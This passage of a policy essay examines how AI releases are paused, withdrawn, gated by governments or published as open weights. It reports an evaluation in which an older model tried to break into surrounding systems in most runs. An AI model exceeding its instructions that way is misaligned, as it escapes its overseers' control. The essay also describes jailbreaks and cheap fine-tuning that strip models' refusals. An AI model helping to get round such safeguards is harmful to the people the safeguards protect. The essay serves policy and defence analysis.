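| The developer cannot contain a severe failure | Stop the model | Everyone |

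A limited response is easier to make quickly because a false alarm then harms fewer people. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o without ending the service, whereas a government order suspended Fable 5 altogether. If a plan's only option is a complete shutdown, staff have a reason to wait for overwhelming proof before acting.

How quickly a model can be suspended depends on authority as much as on technology. In the incident of 20 September, most of the time passed after the alert, so a faster detector would have saved minutes at best. An engineer on duty should be able to suspend a function or a model immediately, without asking an executive whose bonus or sales target depends on it. Restoring access can require more people and more evidence, because a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. AISI contained its own incident within roughly an hour of discovering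 it, which is a useful standard for an organisation that is ready to act.

Automatic stops are faster still. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action before the task continues, but a task running through the API stops. Because the monitor can also stop legitimate work, customers should design their systems so that a half-finished task does no damage.

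A successful release is harder to reverse because more people depend on the model. A hospital may rely on it for patient messages, and a software maintainer may be using it halfway through a repair. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping an older model available, telling customers which replacement they will get, and preserving limited access for urgent defensive work when the risk is low enough. Customers who run essential services should also practise working without the model.

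Replacing a withdrawn model with an older one can make some risks worse. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards off for both models, the older model, Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Moving everyone from Astra back to Sol would reduce the skill available to attackers, but it could increase the number of agents that exceed their instructions. Developers therefore need to test the replacement in advance for the faults that could lead to a withdrawal.

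Withdrawing a hosted model stops only its future use. Attackers keep the exploits and data they obtained with it, and competitors keep the answers they collected to train another model. After stopping the model, the developer therefore has to search its logs, warn the people affected and help them repair their systems. If it has deleted the logs, or agreed never to keep them, it may not know whom to warn.

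An observer can judge much of this before anything goes wrong. A launch date announced before testing ends is a bad sign if the company never moves it, though OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 shows that a planned date need not be binding. It is more serious if the company has set no conditions, since staff can then declare any result good enough. The developer should also rehearse a withdrawal on a small share of real traffic, because its estimate of T is otherwise a guess, and publish how long it took to detect the simulated fault, switch customers to the replacement and restore the service.

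## Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or filter the model's use or revoke access, and it cannot undo the release. For example, after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulated widely, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes.

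With a hosted model, the damage from a mistake depends on how fast the developer responds. Suppose criminals use a model to cause $1 million of damage a day. If the developer stops them after ten days, the total is $10 million. If the weights are public and defenders need two years to make the attack useless, the total is $730 million, and the developer can do nothing in the meantime to reduce it. Publishing the weights therefore requires stronger evidence of safety than any earlier stage.

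### Testing the version an attacker would make

The evidence also has to cover modified versions of the model, because users can change the weights they download. Toh and Jain collect studies of how easily users can remove a model's refusals. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Another did similar damage with only about 100 training examples. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may make it less safe by accident.

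Researchers have also removed refusals from a hosted model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer can detect such an attempt and close the account, but it can do neither when users modify downloaded weights. Those users can also merge the model with others, connect it to tools and publish the result. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model provides little evidence about these modified versions. A developer can't test them all, but it can try to build the most dangerous one itself before publishing the weights.

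In August 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, the model practised capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

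The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 concerns absolute danger. If o3 was below High and the worst version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, then gpt-oss was below High too. That conclusion depends on whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly and whether its fine-tuning came close to what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI has more expertise than most attackers, so its test was demanding. But attackers have years to work on the same weights, with training methods and tools that did not exist in 2025.

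The comparison with other open models is about added risk, because attackers gain little from a new model if they can already download one that is nearly as good. It was a judgement about August 2025, so it can't justify publishing a stronger model later. The method can also mislead when many developers rely on it. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 5% more capable than the last, on some suitable scale, capability rises by 63%. A fixed baseline like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would reveal that rise.

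### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became popular largely because it publishes its weights. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. On 3 December 2026, the company published a summary of a systemic risk policy that sets conditions for future releases and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns a new model to one of three levels by comparing it with existing models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

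| Level | The model's ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval, with staged release considered |
| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

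DeepSeek's red line is the level of risk it considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk left after safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Judging each area separately is sensible because a model with a mediocre overall ranking may still be unusually good at hacking. DeepSeek also decides on hosted access and publication separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or through an API does not authorise releasing its weights for download. DeepSeek could therefore host a model indefinitely without publishing its weights.

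刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek intends to publish must be tested in all four areas without the filters of its hosted service. Testing without the filters is necessary because they stay on DeepSeek's servers when the weights are published. But this test is weaker than OpenAI's, because a model without filters still has the refusals it learned in training, and an attacker can remove those for a few hundred dollars. Neither 刘 nor Exame mentions malicious fine-tuning. DeepSeek also tests a model's inclinations, reasoning that a model able to deceive people is less dangerous if it has no tendency to do so. This offers limited reassurance for published weights, because further training can change the tendency too.

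Under these rules, gpt-oss would probably have been L2 in biology in August 2025, since its modified version may have slightly exceeded other open models but was weaker than o3. DeepSeek would then have had to approve publication explicitly and consider publishing in stages. OpenAI's result would have made approval easy to defend. L3 cases are harder, and there the policy depends almost entirely on the company's judgement.

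DeepSeek decides where each red line lies and how large a margin is sufficient. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that it bases the lines mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the company describes the rules as precautionary and will revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop. DeepSeek cannot reasonably be expected to give exact figures for a risk such as loss of human control, but outsiders cannot check a margin that exists only in internal records. The company could publish the type of test, the comparison models and its reasoning without describing how to misuse the model.

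The company also makes this decision internally. An ethics committee must approve publication at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, law, models and products. It invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. Some members, like OpenAI's leadership, are also responsible for the product's success. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

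A less obvious weakness is that the levels shift whenever a developer publishes a stronger model. That model becomes the standard for L1, so a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek then faces the lightest requirements. DeepSeek's own models can also set the standard. If it publishes an L2 model in January that becomes the strongest with open weights, a successor that falls just short of it in one area would count as L1 in that area. A fixed baseline would solve this problem too.

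Even so, the policy clearly improves on DeepSeek's earlier practice. Transformer reported that the documentation for V3.2, an open-weight model DeepSeek released in December 2025, did not mention any safety tests for dangerous abilities. People deciding whether to use or copy the model therefore had no results to read. DeepSeek may still have run such tests. Three months before the release, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited a source who said the company ran such evaluations internally.

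This was normal among Chinese developers. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the rest may have been too weak to need extensive testing, but the share is still very low for models that others use as a standard of comparison.

### Removing an ability before publication

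Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent had tried another approach before DeepSeek announced its policy, releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Unlike a filter, this protection stays with the weights. It could let the public have a model that is good at writing software but poor at attacking it.

It is hard to remove a model's hacking ability without weakening its programming, because the two skills overlap. A person or model that understands why a piece of code fails is partway to exploiting the failure. Training that only discourages a model from using its hacking ability is as easy to reverse as any other refusal. If the ability is absent, an attacker has to teach it again, which takes more data and money. Developers can use malicious fine-tuning to check whether the ability is gone. If a small amount of training restores most of the model's hacking performance,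 the developer has hidden the ability instead of removing it.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had less cybersecurity ability to remove from its model Kimi K3. In July 2026, Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Such a gap supports publishing the weights if the model's benchmark scores are close to the best it could achieve after fine-tuning.

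### Openness and delay

The first argument for publishing a model's weights is that it allows independent study. Outside evaluators of closed models need the developer's permission, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a developer can restrict them. Anyone can examine open weights, repeat another researcher's experiment and publish an unwelcome result. Open weights also let defenders work on sensitive code without sending it to another company or waiting for approval to use a less restricted model.

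Publishing the weights also makes users less dependent on the developer. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices, withdraws the model or closes. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) points out that if DeepSeek keeps its strongest models closed, companies will depend more on its cloud services. Withholding the weights may then be more profitable as well as safer, which is another reason for a developer to publish the evidence for its decision.

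It is less certain whether open weights spread power widely. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an open licence from real access, because people also need data, computers and expertise to use a model, and these remain concentrated in a few places. No AI system had yet qualified under the international standard for digital public goods, which covers open technology that serves development. Open weights can also shift dependence instead of ending it, since users can keep a model they have downloaded but still need someone to build the next one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* observes that global adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on which suppliers, and that the Chinese government's support for these models may not continue.

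The main argument for delay is that mistakes spread and can't be undone. According to tech360.tv, a Chinese standards body warned in 2025 that publishing models that other products are built on would widen the impact of their flaws and make repairs harder. Each user has to install the corrected version, and an attacker will keep the old one.

Commercial interests affect both sides of the argument. The Decoder notes that most of the companies behind a 2026 letter against regulating open-weight models had business interests in such models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which face price competition from Chinese open models, were reportedly lobbying in private to restrict those models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they make published tests more useful than statements of principle.

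For models well below the frontier, the benefits of openness should usually outweigh the risks, because even a badly misused copy can do only limited harm. Toh and Jain accept this and oppose public downloads only for the most capable systems. For the models in between, which are the disputed cases, developers have options between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

### Steps between hosting and publication

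Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives the developer time to discover dangers while it can still act on them. Three months after GPT-6 Astra launched, AISI found that the model could take over a well-defended simulated network. OpenAI could still change access in response, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights at launch.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that publishing the weights would lead to a loss of $10 billion, and a 50% chance that hosting the model for six months first would reveal the danger if it exists. Hosting first would then reduce the expected loss by $100 million, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. To get this benefit, the developer has to continue malicious fine-tuning and outside testing during the six months, because ordinary use of a filtered product reveals little about what the model can do without filters.

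A developer can also give the weights to a few vetted institutions, such as universities or national testing bodies, so that they can study the model's inner workings and test defences that require access to the weights. A leak from any of them would be permanent, so it is safer to let researchers work with the weights on secure computers that the developer or a public body controls, and to provide copies only for projects that cannot be done that way.

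A developer could also wait until better models are widely available without effective safeguards. If the better models are all hosted and refuse to help attackers, publishing a slightly weaker one can still give attackers something new. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after others had begun to release larger models. Open weights tend to trail closed ones by only months, so the delay need not be long. Before publishing, the developer should also check whether defenders have used the delay to prepare.

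These steps work best when each has conditions for moving to the next. A developer might promise to publish the weights after six months of hosting if fine-tuned versions stay below a stated capability threshold and an outside tester confirms the result. Without such conditions, the developer could keep the model hosted indefinitely for commercial reasons. The developer also needs conditions for withholding the weights, or the hosting period will only delay their release.

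### Checking the decision to publish

An observer should first check which version of the model the developer tested. If all the results come from the hosted product with its safeguards on, they don't show what people could do by running the published weights without those safeguards. A useful report includes results for the exact weights being released, before and after malicious fine-tuning, and the amount of data, computing and expert time the testers used. Testers who spent $200 have shown what a casual attacker could do, but not what a criminal group or a state could do.

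The estimated risk of a release depends on what it is compared with. A developer may say that its release adds no risk because a rival has already published something similar. Transformer warned in 2025 that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing would strengthen this argument among American companies. The argument can be correct even if the rival never tested its model, since attackers already have the weights. But until somebody tests that model, nobody knows how much it helps attackers, and one careless release could be used to justify another.

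When a rival has already published its model's weights, a developer can fine-tune both models in the same way, compare how well they perform dangerous tasks, and publish both sets of results. If the developer's model is much better at a dangerous task, the rival's release is no longer a reason to publish the developer's weights.

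## When governments control the timing of release

A developer's own release checks are weak when the people who run them also want the model launched. Governments can take over part of the release decision. In May and June 2026, the United States agreed to test models that companies submitted, asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models. The European Union (EU) relies on a statute.

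| Kind of gate | Who decides | On what evidence | By when | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company | Government tests, partly classified | Up to 30 days of early access | Not needed, since the company may release anyway |
| Informal request (GPT-5.6) | Formally the company, after a White House request | Further tests and meetings | No stated limit | None, because there is no formal decision |
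| One-off order (Claude Fable 5) | The US Commerce Secretary | A report of a jailbreak | No stated limit | Very little court review |
| Statute (the EU's AI Act) | The European Commission | Its own evaluation and the developer's documents | No approval needed before release | The EU's Court of Justice |

### Voluntary testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models that companies choose to submit. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

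Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to draw out a model's full capabilities. CAISI can also test in classified settings and draw on experts from across government, who may know attack methods that private testers have never seen. But the announcement mentions no result that would delay a release and no deadline for a report, so the company decides whether a bad result stops a launch.

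President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a fuller process. It gave officials until 1 August to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

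News reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, describe those 30 days as coming before public release, but in the order they come before release to "other trusted partners". If a company followed those 30 days with an interval as long as Project Glasswing's 63 days, officials would have the model 93 days before the public.

The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the order for still allowing companies to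 release powerful models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) focused more on the classified tests and the review window, which it considered significant despite their voluntary form.

The order covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. The government keeps its powers under other laws, however, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

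Officials met the August deadline for the framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends this secrecy. It argues that officials have little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. But that doesn't justify concealing who decides, how long they have,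 or what a company can do if it disagrees.

Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products. That keeps the work manageable, but it leaves out foreign models with similar abilities.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

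Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Citing a report on Sam Altman's message to staff, TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says that the administration approved customers case by case and that it was unclear what customers had to show to be approved.

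Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline, so OpenAI had reason to fear that refusing would lead to an order.

The preview began on 26 June and the public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. In between, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had then given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). If the official is right, nobody in government was responsible for the delay, and OpenAI had no decision to appeal. With a formal order, a company at least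 knows who made the decision and when.

The request had the advantages of taking effect before the public had the model and ending quickly. According to TechSpot, officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. To judge whether the 13 days helped, outsiders would need to know what the extra tests found and what changed as a result.

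### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The restriction was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted.

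The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to look for internal tools that called the models indirectly, because a foreign employee using one might also breach the controls.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, officials called Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. They later complained that he did not take the problem seriously enough.

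Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials who heard about the jailbreak had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Anthropic had worked with other parts of the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. That cooperation therefore did not protect the company from officials who had not been involved.

Officials may have had other reasons as well. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was one of their reasons, repairing Fable's safeguards would have addressed only part of the problem.

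#### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic complied but objected to the evidence and the standard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the directive contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It considered the flaws shown in the demonstration minor and already known. It added that all current safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly every new release.

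Anthropic then tested the claim that Fable had given attackers something new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These were the company's own tests, but Sexton found in August that the administration had not explained its decision, so there was no official argument to compare them with.

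The best argument for the government is that a jailbreak of Fable might have exposed the abilities reserved for Mythos users, and officials could not know on the first day how much this one had exposed. That supports a brief restriction while experts test the jailbreak, but it is a poor reason to keep the restriction once they find that the jailbreak works only on tasks that older models can also do.

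A shared scale for jailbreaks would make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on added ability. It might score high on ease of use, since thezvi describes it as little more than asking the model to fix some code. A government could announce in advance which scores would justify a suspension.

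#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that his letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

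In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and technical staff and computing power for testing.

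The repair was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. thezvi had argued that no repair could cleanly separate attack from defence. If weaker models could do the same work, the classifier made Fable less useful without hindering attackers much. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why Fable had to stay offline for 18 days.

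At the start, nobody knew the suspension would be so short. Fortune (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. This left the officials to decide when they were satisfied. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing only weeks before. A company in that position has a strong reason to accept the government's conditions even if they do little for safety.

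Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the decision in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They understood that the Commerce Department had acted under a rule about military-intelligence uses by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. They asked what evidence supported the department's finding, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. These questions matter more because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

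In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, compares the episode to a drug ban in a country without a drug regulator. After a few patients have side effects, the government bans the drug indefinitely, going from almost no control to extreme strictness within weeks. By this analogy, a routine process is useful even to a company that wants little regulation, because without one, alarmed officials have few options between a telephone call and a ban.

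### What the laws control

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers do not need approval to release a model in the EU, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the conditions for systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk if training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can often predict that total when they plan a training run, so the Commission may learn of a model long before its launch.

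The Commission can then evaluate the model and, where necessary, ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in court. This process is clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, but it works mainly after release. The EU's norm of at least 20 business days for outside testing applies before launch, but it comes from a voluntary code.

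To use a power to withdraw models, governments also need to learn about incidents. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers.

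American state laws deal mainly with disclosure. Amodei, whose company supported SB-53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, describes all three as transparency laws. SB-53 affects timing in one small way, by requiring a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day of release. But no official can reject the report and stop the release.

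New York came closer to setting a legal condition for release. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed that ban when it revised the law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Congress could still override some state rules, and the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June that would do so temporarily.

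The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

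None of these commitments gives the government a say in when a model is released. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported, but Clayton would need a legal power that the accord doesn't provide to hold back a model. The accord could still delay a release if an auditor's warning persuades a company's board to wait.

### Proposals for a power to block

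Two months after the accord, Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules. In June he had compared powerful models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspections. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test each model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, but the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism.

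The rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing over time, so it wants regulators to review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what models can do.

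In his November essay, Amodei keeps the power to block releases and adds controls on earlier stages, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before internal use. He also wants a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and a law that directly slows the development of the most powerful models. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second approach, with a regulator setting the levels.

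Amodei's plan identifies who could stop a release, so it is more useful as a design for government control than OpenAI's call, made the same day, for industry-wide limits.

Sexton also wants mandatory vetting, with defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit, and officials could reverse it. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. CAISI can easily use classified information, but the White House could interfere as it did with Fable. Private auditors would be further from political control, but the companies they audit would pay them.

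The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on such auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

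### Objections to a mandatory gate

Testing every frontier model requires money and staff that the government does not yet have. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Even if testing is mandatory, a weak agency may have little power to stop releases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this argument about a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead with release if CAISI missed the deadline.

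Suppose a government agency has one testing team, which needs 20 working days for each model and can therefore test 13 models in a year of 260 working days. If five developers each release four models that year, at least seven of the 20 will come out before the team has finished testing them. A second team would raise the capacity to 26, although several launches in the same month could still overwhelm both. Holding every model until its tests are complete would solve this problem but let an underfunded agency delay safe models indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is a fixed deadline that the agency can extend once if it gives a specific reason.

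Ball objects more broadly to licensing, arguing that AI poses so many different risks that one agency could hardly understand them all, and that both the industry and its opponents would pressure the agency (Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). Amodei's limit of four risks makes the task more manageable, but it leaves a lot of power with whoever decides what counts as unacceptable.

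The Fable case shows why that power is worrying. Sexton points out that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, and that Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had already broken down. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, since they were responding to a report about Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later that month. But they published no standard that would let anyone rule out retaliation. A law could reduce the risk by requiring officials to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

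Another objection is that established companies will write rules that hold back their competitors, a practice known as regulatory capture. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged the company's fears sincere, but people with sincere fears can still propose rules that favour their employer. Anthropic's thresholds partly address the objection by exempting most small companies. But a well-funded newcomer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research would still have to comply, perhaps before it has much revenue.

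The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture, because capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the AI debate is public, UA.News reports. His argument has been weaker since October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Legislators can address the problem by publishing drafts early and asking smaller developers what the rules would cost them.

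Early testing also gives the government a powerful tool before anyone else has it. Semafor notes that advance knowledge of a model could help the United States with offensive hacking. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models qualify. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to exploit it secretly instead of telling the software's maker. The order provides for limits on how officials use a submitted model, and for a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate repairs. A law could go further by requiring that a model be used only for testing during the review, and by setting a deadline for reporting flaws that testers find.

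Other countries have even less protection. The 26 June permission covered American institutions, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor.

### Judging a government hold

When a government delays a model's release, an observer should first look for the rule it applied. Officials can keep test questions secret and still publish the threshold in general terms, name the person who decides and report the outcome. If they publish none of this, companies can't prepare for the review, and the public can't tell whether the delay was due to caution or favouritism.

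A hold should also have an end date. For example, it could expire after 14 days unless officials renew it in writing and explain which risk remains. This would help customers plan and would make it harder to use delay as a bargaining tool. Officials should have to tell the developer what to fix and respond within a few days of receiving the fix.

Unequal treatment is harder to judge because models differ in their abilities, safeguards and number of users. Officials can compare models fairly by trying a reported jailbreak on similar ones before issuing an order, or within days of issuing it if the danger is too urgent to wait. If the jailbreak works on those models too, officials should restrict them as well, drop the order, or explain why the first model is more dangerous.

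## What organisations measure and reward

A government can hold a model back for a few weeks, but company employees make most release decisions without any official being involved. Companies judge these employees partly by countable results such as benchmark rank, launch date, number of users or revenue. Good testing produces no comparable figure, because when it prevents an attack or accident, nobody can say afterwards when that event would have happened. A similar difficulty arises in training models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as harder to measure than skills such as mathematics, and therefore harder to optimise.

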